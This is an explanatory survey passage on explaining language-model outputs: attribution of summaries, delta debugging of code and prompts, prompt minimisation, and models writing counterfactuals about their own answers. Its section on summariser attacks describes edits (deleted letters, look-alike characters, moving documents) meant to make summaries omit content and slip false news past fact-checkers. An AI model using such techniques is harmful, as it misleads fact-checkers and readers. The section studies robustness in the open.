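*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes MExGen, a method that explains the whole summary at once. MExGen first scores the article's sentences, then divides the most important ones into phrases and scores those. The scoring requires a "scalarizer", a function that turns the model's output into a number measuring how similar it is to the original summary.

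If the model's probabilities are available, MExGen can keep the original summary $y$ of $\ell$ tokens fixed and measure how probable it remains when the input is changed to $x$:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Alternatively, the method lets the model write a new summary and compares it with the original, for example with BERTScore, which estimates similarity in meaning. This comparison can disagree with a measure based on the original summary's probability. If removing a sentence makes the model write "shut" instead of "close", the original wording becomes less probable but the meaning stays the same.

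Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested three ways of scoring within MExGen: leave-one-out, C-LIME and L-SHAP. The last two also remove small groups of sentences or phrases together. The team then removed up to 20% of each article in order of importance and measured how much the summary changed. Higher numbers in the table mean the ranking found more influential text, but they are comparable only within a row.

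| Data and summariser | PartitionSHAP, an earlier method | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, DistilBart | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| XSum, Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/DM, DistilBart | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/DM, Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |

Removing groups of sentences or phrases helped in every row, though not always by much. In the automatic tests, scores based on the model's probabilities held up best when the researchers changed the measure of success. But when 88 machine-learning practitioners compared explanations of XSum summaries, they thought BERTScore explained the model's behaviour better. The researchers note that the survey measures perceptions, not fidelity, so it doesn't overturn the automatic result.

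The published version, *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2025), adds a comparison between MExGen and language models that explain their own outputs. MExGen's rankings were more faithful, even when the self-explanations came from a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3. However, in the user study for *CafGa* (2025), a tool for customising such explanations, people found CafGa's explanations more useful than MExGen's.

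Different explanation methods also disagree about the same summary. Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, reduced the disagreement by dividing articles into segments before applying the methods. Explanations that agree can still be wrong, since several methods could share the same flaw.

### Tracing a single statement

A reader who doubts a summary usually doubts one statement in it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, score each sentence of the source by its effect on the probability of a chosen statement, given the words before it. They call this context attribution. Their method removes random sets of sentences, runs the model each time, and fits a simple formula to the results:

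$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the statement, $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is kept and 0 if it is removed, and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough, while leave-one-out would have needed 98 runs in addition to the original.

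Random removal also helps when an article states a fact twice, the OR case in which leave-one-out gives both sentences a score of zero. Suppose a statement has a probability of 0.9 if at least one of two sentences is present and 0.1 if neither is. Fitting the formula to all four combinations gives each sentence a weight of 2.2. But, as with Shapley values, the weights would be the same if the statement needed both sentences.

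Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sentences that caused a statement from sentences that support it. In an example from Xu and Durrett, an article reports that a dressage horse will retire after the Olympics, but the summary wrongly says that its rider, Charlotte Dujardin, will. No sentence in the article supports this, but the one about the horse's retirement probably helped to cause it, so someone looking for the cause of the mistake needs that sentence. Someone checking facts wants supporting sentences, and *Where did you get that?* (2025) compares two ways to find them. Analysts preferred sentences chosen by embedding similarity over those chosen by a model that judges whether one text implies another.

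#### Facts the model has already learned

If a model learned a fact in training, removing that fact from the source may not change the model's output. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by training three language models on documents about cybersecurity. They then asked questions accompanied by six passages, three from those documents and three from documents the models had not been trained on. Four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, ranked the passages differently before and after the training, with agreement between the rankings of 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

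Trinh and colleagues consider this unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer should score the same whether or not the model has already learned its content. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, by contrast, want the method to attribute a statement to no part of the source if the model relied on its training. Their position fits the usual meaning of faithfulness better, since training changed the model and its explanation should be able to change too. But users need to know that a low score can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model did not need it. When Trinh and colleagues adapted the methods to detect which passages the models had already learned, the results were close to guessing.

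A low score doesn't show that the model relied on memory. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses trained classifiers to tell whether an answer came from the supplied text or from memory. When either would have been enough (the OR case, with the model's memory as the second copy), the classifiers attributed 87.1% of answers to the text. This figure is approximate because the classifiers did worse when the correct answer appeared in an unrelated passage.

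These experiments used questions, but Trinh and colleagues also compared the methods on CNN/DM summaries. With Qwen3 32B, removing the part of the article that AttriBoT ranked highest reduced the summary's log-probability by 64.0, compared with 55.9 for ContextCite, 49.1 for TracLLM and 14.5 for TokenShapley. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, so a test that removes one part favours it. ContextCite was slightly better at predicting the effect of removing random sets of sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.84.

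### Replacing words in the source

Attackers of summarisers also have no label to target. Seq2Sick, a 2018 gradient-based attack on summarisation and translation models, defines success in two ways. The new output must either differ from the original at every word position or contain keywords the attacker chose. A complete change of wording may leave the meaning intact, so the keyword version is more useful as an explanation. It can show which edit to an article brings a particular name into the summary.

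Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, tried to make summarisers omit content. Someone spreading false news might do this to keep a story out of a fact-checker's automatic summary. Because summarisers tend to favour the start, the researchers edited the opening sentences of the first document in a set of news reports, changing important words that also appeared in the summary. The table shows how often the summary still included the opening sentences.

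| Summariser | No edit | Letters deleted | Synonyms | Look-alike characters in words | First document moved to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 87.4% | 17.4% | 36.2% | 16.3% | 10.9% |
| PEGASUS | 82.7% | 24.4% | 38.6% | 18.2% | 14.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.7% | 92.1% | 87.3% | 36.6% | 21.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 91.5% | 91.5% | 90.2% | 64.7% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 94.9% | 92.9% | 89.3% | 32.9% | 11.9% |

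The chatbots, all now several generations old, handled typing errors and synonyms well. The older summarisers did not, although some of their apparent failures may come from the measurement. The researchers checked whether the edited sentences appeared in the summary. If that check depends on exact wording, a summary that corrected a misspelling could count as omitting the sentence.

The last column is the most informative as an explanation. Moving a document removed the opening sentences from most summaries without changing any of the document's words, so those sentences were evidently included largely because they came first. HotFlip and input reduction would not test this directly, because they replace or delete words without reordering them.

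Li and Liu (2023), in *Summarization Attack via Paraphrasing (Student Abstract)*, report that replacing words rarely affects advanced summarisers. They rewrite whole sentences instead. Their finding about word replacement seems to conflict with BART's results above. The difference may partly reflect different tests for whether a summary has changed, since a summary can lose one sentence and otherwise stay much the same.

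### What should a counterfactual summary be?

Consider an invented article about a factory that will close in May. It mentions early on that 300 people work there, and a model summarises it as "A factory with 300 workers will close in May." Several edits could change that summary:

| Edit to the article | New summary | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "firm" becomes "company" | A plant employing 300 will shut in May. | only the wording |
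| "May" becomes "June" | A factory with 300 workers will close in June. | a fact, correctly |
| the staff numbers move to the last paragraph | A factory will close in May. | the selection of facts |
| "orders" becomes "ordres" | A factory with 300 workers will open in May. | a fact, wrongly |

Only the last edit is clearly adversarial. Changing "May" to "June" explains where the date came from, but not why the summary mentions a date. Moving the staff numbers explains why the summary included them. Neither edit answers both questions, so a counterfactual for a summary should start with a particular statement and an alternative to it. For the staff numbers, the alternative could be a different number or no number.

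The third edit is hard to call adversarial, because leaving out the staff numbers is not an error. An article has many acceptable summaries, so defining an adversarial example as an input that receives a wrong output works for false statements but not for most omissions.

An edit meant to change only the chosen statement can also change the rest of the summary, because one different word can alter everything the model writes after it. Keeping the summary's original words fixed up to the statement avoids some of this, but the test then misses indirect effects like that of "Khan" on the surname. Many chatbots also choose words partly at random, so two summaries of the same unedited article can differ. A fair test would compare several summaries of the original with several of the edited version.

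In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) test whether explanations help people predict the text a model generates, extending earlier tests in which people predicted labels. They suggest that such tests are better suited to tasks that require a skill than to tasks that require knowledge.

#### Input reduction and HotFlip on summaries

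Nobody appears to have directly tested whether input reduction or HotFlip produces good explanations of summaries. In their survey *Explainability Meets Text Summarization*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2024) found one study that applied both methods to a summariser, a T5 model for Arabic news. They treat both methods as adversarial attacks and warn that these might not give interpretable insights. Only two of the 17 studies of explainable summarisation they cover had people evaluate the explanations. Researchers have also reduced the inputs of models that summarise computer code, but programs are very different from news articles.

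HotFlip and input reduction could both work on summaries in principle. HotFlip needs only a loss, and the negative log-probability of the original summary could serve as one. But a swap that raises this loss may only make the model prefer another wording, so someone would still have to read the new summary to see whether its meaning changed. The result of input reduction would depend heavily on what counts as the same summary. If the summary had to stay identical, reduction might stop after a few deletions and leave most of the article. If only one statement had to survive, Xu and Durrett's results suggest that a sentence or two would often remain, and perhaps a single word such as "minister", which would be as hard to interpret as "did" was for the question about Tesla.

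## Smallest programs and prompts that keep a model's output

Programmers had to decide what counts as the same output long before anyone tried to explain a model-generated summary. When a program crashes on a large file, a developer wants the smallest part of the file that still causes the same crash. *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (Hildebrandt and Zeller, 2000) automated this search with a method called delta debugging. Researchers have since applied it to models that read code and to prompts for large language models.

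### Delta debugging

In July 1999, the developers of the Mozilla web browser had more than 370 open bug reports to simplify. In one case, the browser crashed after 95 user actions while handling a page with 896 lines of code. In 139 test runs, Hildebrandt and Zeller's program found that three of the actions and one of the lines were enough to cause the crash.

Their algorithm, ddmin, requires only a test that reports whether a shortened input still gives the output of interest:

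1. Split the input into two parts of about equal size and test each part alone. If one keeps the output, discard the rest and start again with that part.
2. If neither does, test the complement of each part, meaning everything except that part. If a complement keeps the output, continue with it.
3. If no complement does either, split the input into twice as many parts and test the new parts and their complements.
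4. Stop when each part is a single piece, such as a word or a character, and no piece can go.

With the AND rule for "hate" and "women", ddmin shortens "I hate loud women" as follows:

| Text tested | Classifier's output | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate", "loud women" | not hateful | split into four words |
| "I", "hate", "loud", "women" | not hateful | leave out one word at a time |
| "hate loud women" | hateful | drop "I" |
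| "hate women" | hateful | drop "loud" |

The search stops after eight tests, because it already knows that neither remaining word is enough alone.

The search is faster when one word is enough. For the toy review "A great cast, a dull plot, but great fun", ddmin tests the first four words, then "A great", then "A" and finally "great". That takes four runs of the model, while input reduction with leave-one-out scores takes 45. If ddmin always tested the second part first, it would end with "fun" instead, so the result depends on the test order as well as the model. For an input of $n$ pieces, the number of tests ranges from about $2\log_2 n$ in the best case to $n^2 + 3n$ in the worst.

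The result is minimal only in a limited sense, which Hildebrandt and Zeller call 1-minimal. If $T(c) = 1$ means that the pieces $c$ keep the output, then $c$ is 1-minimal when

$$T(c) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad T(c \setminus \{\delta\}) = 0 \ \text{ for every piece } \delta \in c$$

As with SIS, it might still be possible to remove two pieces together when neither can be removed alone. Hildebrandt and Zeller reduced a C program that crashed a compiler from 755 characters to 77. The reduced program contains "j + 1". Deleting only the plus sign or only the 1 makes the program invalid, but deleting both would leave it valid, and it might still crash the compiler. Ruling out every such combination would mean testing nearly $2^{77}$ subsets.

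A 1-minimal result is truly minimal if adding pieces never destroys the output. In that case, if a smaller part of the result were enough, removing any single piece outside that part would also keep the output, and ddmin would have removed it. Text models don't behave this way, since adding "Tuesday" to "great" changes the toy model's output. Input reduction with gradient scores doesn't even guarantee a 1-minimal result, because it stops when removing the lowest-ranked word changes the output, without trying the other words.

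Newer versions are meant to choose better deletions. *AutoDiDact*, a 2026 paper on inferring an input's structure, lists some that follow the grammar of a programming language and one that uses a probabilistic model.

### Programs cut down to fragments

Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, used ddmin to shrink the inputs of four neural networks. Two of the networks summarised a Java method by predicting its name. The other two looked for wrongly used variables in Python code. For each shortened program, the network had to predict the same name as before, or the same location and correction for the wrong variable.

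| Task | Network | Average share of removable tokens deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a method | Code2Vec | 62.4% |
| Naming a method | Code2Seq | 61.2% |
| Finding a misused variable | RNN | 93.6% |
| Finding a misused variable | Transformer | 89.4% |

The figures near 90% exclude the variable names, which had to stay because the network's answer points to them. With variable names included, the final programs were two to five times shorter than the originals.

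The naming networks could read only valid Java. For each method, ddmin tried about 350 shortened versions on average, of which about 37 were valid and 34 kept the prediction. Far more deletions therefore failed because they produced invalid Java than because they changed the prediction, so the lower percentages don't show that these networks needed more of the code. The variable-misuse networks accepted any sequence of tokens, so their fragments didn't have to be valid Java.

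In one example, Code2Vec correctly named an Android method `onCreate`. The method's body calls `super.onCreate`, which a programmer would take as a sign that the method replaces one of the same name. Deleting single characters reduced the method to `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`, where the first `onCreate` is the name to predict. Code2Vec still predicted it, with a score of 0.79 instead of 1.0. The call to `onCreate` remained, but "super" was reduced to "s" and the other signs of Android code were gone. Code2Vec could therefore make the prediction without them, although it may have used them when they were there.

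The fragments for misused variables make more sense than the one-word question "did". In one function, `mtime` appears where `name` should be. The RNN's fragment keeps the call that contains the mistake, while the Transformer's keeps a later line that assigns `mtime`, which is suspicious because the function has already used the variable. A programmer might mention either clue. Rabin and colleagues call these clues shortcuts, but accept that they reflect meaningful patterns in code.

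The choice of what to delete also affects the explanation. Code2Vec correctly predicted the name `main` for another method. Deleting whole grammatical units left only the header and an empty body, while deleting characters also left a call to `Main` in the body. Someone who saw only one of these results could misjudge which part of the method Code2Vec needed.

On average, about as many tokens could be deleted without changing a wrong prediction (64.8%) as without changing a correct one (62.9%). The size of the remaining code fragment therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether the prediction is right. In Carter and colleagues' image experiments, by contrast, misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets.

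In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) reduced programs that networks had correctly labelled as vulnerable to attack, allowing only versions that compiled, and used a conventional bug-finding tool to check whether the original bug remained. The networks had caught more than 90% of the vulnerable programs, but the figure fell to around 60% when the researchers counted only cases where the bug survived the reduction.

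This is stronger evidence of a fault than a one-word question, because a working program without the bug has a correct label and the network got it wrong. But it doesn't prove that the network ignored the bug in the full program. The bug and some irrelevant pattern might each have been enough to produce the label, and ddmin could have removed the bug first.

### Choosing a sameness test for prompts

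Like summaries, chatbots' replies have no label to compare. If researchers require very little of the reply to stay the same, nearly all of the prompt can be removed. *DDOR* (2026) tests only whether the model refuses, and it shortened one request for help with a misleading email for a security training exercise to "create misleading".

Reduction can also remove text that matters if the test is too easy to pass. In *SkillReducer*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) shortened the descriptions that help a coding agent decide when to load a skill, which is a set of instructions. Their quick test asked a language model to pick the right skill from six candidates. They then tried the shortened descriptions in the coding agent Claude Code. Of the 536 skills that the agent had loaded with their original descriptions, 284 (53%) needed some or all of the original text restored. Some of these failures may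 have come from rewording, because the method also paraphrased the text that ddmin had left.

#### The same logical formulas

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) uses a stricter test. In its task, the model reads two successive requests for a Python function, lists the requirements in each and combines them in a logical formula such as P1 → (C1 ∧ C2 ∧ C3). The prompt includes a worked example to imitate (few-shot prompting). The paper's method, DD-FSM, uses ddmin to shorten the example and the surrounding instructions, which together total 1,749 characters.

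A shortened prompt passes if the model writes the same formulas as it did with the full prompt, even if the rest of the reply differs. It must do so for two different pairs of requests, and again in a repeat run. Alfageeh and colleagues ran the search on six models at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

| Model | Parameters | Removed at temperature 0 | Removed at temperature 0.5 |
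|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 48.3% | 55.1% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 63.5% | 72.8% |
| Mistral Small | 24 billion | 38.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 70.4% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 87.3% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 79.8% | 78.4% |

The average was 65.3%. Alfageeh and colleagues conclude that models need the example's "logical skeleton" more than its prose. Notes on how the second request related to the first lost 72.6% of their characters, compared with 50.6% for the formulas, 45.5% for the requirements and 42.6% for the labels of the requests. This gives their conclusion some support, but the formulas also lost about half of their characters, and the results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 17 to 26 percentage points for these four parts.

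The shortened prompts often failed on other models. At temperature 0, prompts shortened for one model produced usable output on another in 22 of 30 pairings, with an average accuracy of 78.1%. Counting the eight failures as zero lowers the average to about 57%. Gemma's prompt, at about 90 tokens, worked on all five other models with an average accuracy of 96.7%. Llama 3.3's prompt had only about 29 tokens and averaged about 49%. A prompt that is enough for one model may therefore leave out information that another needs.

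#### Model size or model family?

Alfageeh and colleagues call model size "the dominant factor" in how much text ddmin can remove, but elsewhere they say differences between model families matter more. Size alone accounts for 54% of the variation in their results, with removal rising 4.3 percentage points for each additional 10 billion parameters. The variable they call family accounts for 91%.

However, their "family" variable has a separate category for each of the six models, even the two Llamas and the two Qwens. It therefore captures every difference between the models, including size, so it had to fit at least as well as size alone. The 91% shows only that two runs of the same model tend to give similar results.

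The evidence for size is also weaker than it looks, because the 12 results come from only six models. The reported p-value is 0.006, meaning that a trend this strong would be very unlikely if size made no difference. Averaging the two runs for each model raises it to about 0.07. The larger Llama and the larger Qwen did allow more deletion than the smaller ones, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma allowed 16.5 points more than a Llama of almost the same size, and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral allowed the least of all.

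All 12 runs used the same prompt and the same two pairs of requests. A worked example should help with any request, but this search could delete anything unnecessary for those two pairs. A more concise example would also have less to remove. The 65.3% therefore applies only to this prompt and is not an estimate of how much of a typical prompt is unnecessary.

### Rewriting a prompt instead of deleting from it

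Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Minimization*, tried three methods of having language models rewrite 60 long prompts as briefly as possible. The first shortens a prompt repeatedly, the second keeps several of the best versions and varies them, and the third trains the model to write shorter prompts. The table gives the length of the rewritten prompts as a share of the original length, and the BERTScore between the answers to the rewritten and original prompts.

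| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: length | Llama 3.1 8B: BERTScore | Qwen 2.5 32B: length | Qwen 2.5 32B: BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shortening | 8% | 0.88 | 17% | 0.89 |
| Keeping several versions | 4% | 0.89 | 19% | 0.90 |
| Training | 22% | 0.89 | 25% | 0.89 |

Here the smaller model produced the shorter prompts, the opposite of the size trend in DD-FSM. But each model answered prompts it had written itself, so the result may only mean that Llama rewrites more aggressively.

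#### Does a BERTScore of 0.89 mean the same answer?

BERTScore compares the tokens of two texts using embeddings that depend on context. Its scores usually fall in a narrow range. *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note from the metric's developers, reports that scores from one commonly used model often lie between 0.85 and 0.95. In the forum discussion *Why this BERTScore has a high precision?*, "who are you" and "look at the dogs" score 0.8612. The narrow range of Juston and colleagues' scores suggests that they did not rescale them. If so, 0.89 is weak evidence that two answers mean the same thing.

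They also set no minimum score. Their examples show that the search minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{length ratio} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times (1 - \text{BERTScore})$$

so a worse answer is acceptable if the prompt is short enough. Suppose an irrelevant prompt has 5% of the original length and its answer scores 0.86. The total would be 0.095. That beats Qwen's best result from repeated shortening on a prompt about AI and society, which was 0.126. Long answers on unrelated subjects might score below 0.86, but the example shows how heavily the formula can favour brevity.

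One original prompt was a request for an explanation of photosynthesis for 10th-grade students, covering the Calvin cycle, the pores in leaves and the effects of deforestation. Llama reduced it to "Photosynthesis in 5 steps", with a BERTScore of 0.889. An earlier version that still mentioned the students and "real-world disruptions" scored 0.882. The score therefore did not reflect the loss of most of the request in the final prompt.

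#### Does the new prompt explain the old one?

The rewritten photosynthesis prompt asks for five steps, but the original doesn't. Because a rewritten prompt may include requests that aren't in the original, it may not be a minimal sufficient input. It is a different request that gets a similar answer, which can save time and money. To find out whether the mention of deforestation affected the original answer, someone would have to remove it from the original prompt and compare the results.

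Rewritten prompts are usually easier to read than the fragments ddmin leaves, but how readable they are depends on how researchers measure length. Juston and colleagues count characters, and in one case the trained Qwen model shortened the photosynthesis prompt by writing part of it in Chinese.

### When the same prompt gives different answers

Random sampling makes any of these tests less reliable. A shortened prompt that produces the right output with probability $q$ passes a test of $k$ independent runs with probability $q^k$. If $q$ is 0.7, the prompt passes a two-run test 49% of the time, and a search that tries many candidates is likely to accept some prompts this unreliable. Ten runs would lower the pass rate to 3%, but a prompt that works 97% of the time would then fail the test about a quarter of the time.

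DD-FSM may delete too much when a model's outputs are unstable, although Alfageeh and colleagues argue that its repeat run prevents this. When they ran each shortened prompt ten more times, only four of the six models matched the original formulas every time at temperature 0, and only three did at 0.5. At temperature 0, the larger Qwen left out one requirement from each formula for the second pair of requests. It did better with prompts shortened for Gemma, Mistral and the smaller Llama, which suggests that its own prompt had lost too much.

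Juston and colleagues' search has a similar problem. It tested "Photosynthesis in 5 steps and disruptions" three times and got BERTScores of 0.877, 0.880 and 0.888. It recorded each increase as an improvement, although the prompt had not changed. These differences are about as large as those between the methods in the table.

As with summaries, a fairer test would compare repeated runs of the full and shortened prompts. Xu and Durrett's comparison of next-word probabilities avoids sampling, but it requires access to those probabilities.

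## Whether language models can write counterfactuals for their own outputs

A language model can classify a text and also rewrite it, so someone who wants a counterfactual for its output can simply ask it for one. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested such edits in three steps:

1. The model answers a question about an input, such as whether a CV suits a senior software job.
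2. It makes a small edit to the input that should change its own answer.
3. In a new conversation, it answers the same question about the edited input.

In one example, Llama 2 rejected an applicant with a biology degree, changed the degree to computer science, and accepted the edited CV. The model needs to evaluate the edited CV in a new conversation, because if the request for a "yes" is still in the context, it may answer "yes" for that reason alone.

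FIZLE also relies on a chatbot's edits, but the chatbot has to predict how a separate classifier behaves. When a model writes a counterfactual for its own output, the same network produces the edit and the answers before and after it, so it could in principle draw on its own decision process.

Early results were poor. Madsen and colleagues tested five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on four tasks. Film reviews were the only task on which Llama 2 and Mistral consistently wrote counterfactuals that changed their own answers, and Falcon did badly on every task.

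### Do the edits change the answer?

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They chose a new answer at random and asked the model to edit the input so that it would lead to that answer. On sentences from film reviews, five of the seven models succeeded more than 90% of the time. When the question was whether a person earned over $50,000, success ranged from 6% to 100%, leaving out one model that hardly ever produced an edit. On school maths problems, no model succeeded more than 13% of the time.

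The maths test was the strictest because the new answer had to be a particular number. In one problem, someone puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds another 2 pounds and doubles the total. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered 16. When asked to change the problem so that the answer became 25, it replaced the first 2 pounds with 3, which gives 22. Given the changed problem in a new conversation, the model answered 26. Starting with 3.5 pounds would have worked, so the failure may have more to do with arithmetic than with self-knowledge.

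Using a new conversation also affects the results on maths problems. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had a success rate of 0% on the edited problems in a new conversation, compared with 86% on the same problems when the earlier conversation stayed visible.

In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results with the basic prompt, the larger of two models from the same family did better in 12 of 18 comparisons and tied in one, although the researchers write that smaller models tended to do better.

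### How much of the edit was necessary?

An edit that rewrites everything will often change the answer, but it explains little. To judge how much of an edit was necessary, we have to compare it with the smallest edit that would have worked, and nobody can search all possible texts for that. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues avoided this problem by using small tables of data converted into text. The models predicted a person's income from age and education, a house's price from its size and numbers of rooms and floors, and heart disease from four facts about a patient. Each table held every allowed combination of values, fewer than 2,000 in all, so the researchers could run a model on the whole table and see exactly where its answer changed.

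They measured the distance between two rows $z$ and $z'$ with $p$ features as

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\text{range}_k}$$

The excess distance of a successful edit from $z$ to $z'$ is $d(z, z') - d(z, z^*)$, where $z^*$ is the closest row that gets the other answer. Suppose a model predicts that a house with 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and one floor is worth less than $1.5 million, and would change its answer at 4,500 square feet. The closest successful edit changes only the area to 4,500, a distance of 0.04. Raising every feature to its maximum also changes the answer, but at a distance of 0.73, so its excess distance is 0.69. An edit to 3,500 square feet is smaller than either but doesn't change the answer.

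Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They asked for any edit that would change the answer in one prompt, and for the smallest such edit in another, which also explained how to calculate the distance. The table shows averages across the seven models. Validity is the share of edits that changed the answer, and excess distance is calculated only for those edits.

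| Task | Any edit: validity | Any edit: excess distance | Smallest edit: validity | Smallest edit: excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When the models could choose any edit, they usually changed the input much more than necessary. When o3 had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, it set every feature to its maximum 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest edit, the models usually made one too small to change their answer. They found a smallest successful edit only 14.9% of the time on average.

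The most likely cause of the failures is that the models did not predict their own answers. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning about house prices, the researchers found no explicit attempt to do so, and the model often treated the decision as another model's. Instructing the model to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Unstable answers were not the cause, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income task, because 91.4% of its failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. The distance formula was also not too hard for the best models, since o3 picked the closest of four houses in all 1,000 trials.

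### Larger models change their own answers more often

A later study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, looks more encouraging. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models judged whether a film review was positive and, on a version of SNLI, whether one text implied another. The table shows flip rates averaged over three prompts.

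| Task | Llama, 1B → 70B parameters | Qwen, 1.5B → 72B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 4.2% → 89.3% | 12.4% → 87.3% |
| Inference | 19.8% → 88.5% | 51.4% → 93.6% |

The rank correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87. After allowing for the task, model family and prompt, each doubling of size added about 12 percentage points to the flip rate on average, but the gains shrink as models grow. Going from Llama 8B to Llama 70B is more than three doublings, but it raised the flip rate on film reviews only from 79.9% to 82.4% with the basic prompt.

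The smallest models failed even though they made large edits. With the basic prompt, Llama 1B's edits to film reviews had an average edit distance of about half the length of the text, but they changed the model's answer only 3% of the time.

Kalyvas and colleagues also measured what share of each edit fell within passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. This share too rose with model size (correlation 0.78). They take this to mean that larger models better identify the evidence behind their own decisions, but agreement with annotators only tests plausibility. Similarly, *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations, says that comparing models' counterfactuals with human-written ones measures how well models mimic human editing.

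#### Asking for a rationale first

The three prompts differed in what the model saw or did before editing. The basic prompt gave it the text and the label in a new conversation. Another continued the conversation in which the model had chosen the label. The rationale prompt had the model list the words responsible for the label and then change as few of them as possible. These are averages over all ten models and both tasks, where closeness is 1 minus the edit distance:

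| Prompt | Flip rate | Closeness | Share of edits in human-marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 61.8% | 0.75 | 40% |
| Same conversation | 65.4% | 0.76 | 43% |
| Rationale first | 62.9% | 0.80 | 46% |

Asking for a rationale made the edits smaller and closer to the human annotations. Kalyvas and colleagues also say that it made the edits less faithful. On average, this is true compared with continuing the conversation, but not compared with the basic prompt. Relative to the basic prompt, the rationale prompt lowered the average flip rate from 90% to 84% for the three Qwen models with at least 14 billion parameters, but raised the flip rate in 11 of the other 14 comparisons.

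Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also got mixed results from prompting for a rationale, which can make an edit look better without making it more likely to work. The prompt cut Llama 3.3 70B's success rate from 90% to 47% on decisions such as whether to grant a loan, but raised it from 88% to 93% on tweets about finance.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Mayne and colleagues call self-generated counterfactuals ineffective at best, while Kalyvas and colleagues consider them useful evidence if someone checks them. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" makes a review clearly positive, so the editor doesn't need to know where the model's answer changes. But knowing that larger houses cost more isn't enough to predict whether a particular model will change its answer at 4,000 or 4,500 square feet.

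The studies also measure the size of edits differently. Closeness is the share of the text that stayed the same, but an edit that leaves 80% of a review unchanged may still replace ten words where one would have been enough. Kalyvas and colleagues say they don't claim to have found the smallest possible edits. They could have checked whether each change was necessary by undoing it alone and rerunning the model.

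Kalyvas and colleagues asked for minimal changes, but they gave no formula and did not ask the model to stop just past the point where its answer changed. Their results are therefore most comparable with those for Mayne and colleagues' "any edit" prompt, and the two sets of results largely agree. Flip rates were 78% to 100% for Mayne and colleagues' models and 82% to 96% for Kalyvas and colleagues' models with at least 32 billion parameters.

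The findings on model size also conflict less than they seem to. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but the smallest model whose size they give has 27 billion parameters. Most of the improvement Kalyvas and colleagues found came below that size. Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may do better near the point where their answers change.

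### What a successful flip proves

If a model's edit to an input changes its answer in a new conversation, the edit as a whole caused the change for that input. This does not show that the model used information about its own decision process to write the edit. Almost anyone asked to make "the film was dull" positive would write something like "the film was engaging", whichever classifier the edit was meant for.

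Several results suggest that general knowledge is often enough to write a counterfactual that works. When Madsen and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B how "you" or "a human" would classify a text, the wording made little difference to whether its edits worked. In their basic prompt, Kalyvas and colleagues mentioned only "the classifier" and did not tell the model that it had chosen the label itself, yet Qwen 72B's edits still changed its own answer on 94% of film reviews. In the iFlip experiments, Llama 3.3 70B did almost as well in a single attempt when it edited film reviews to change the label given by a separate BERT classifier.

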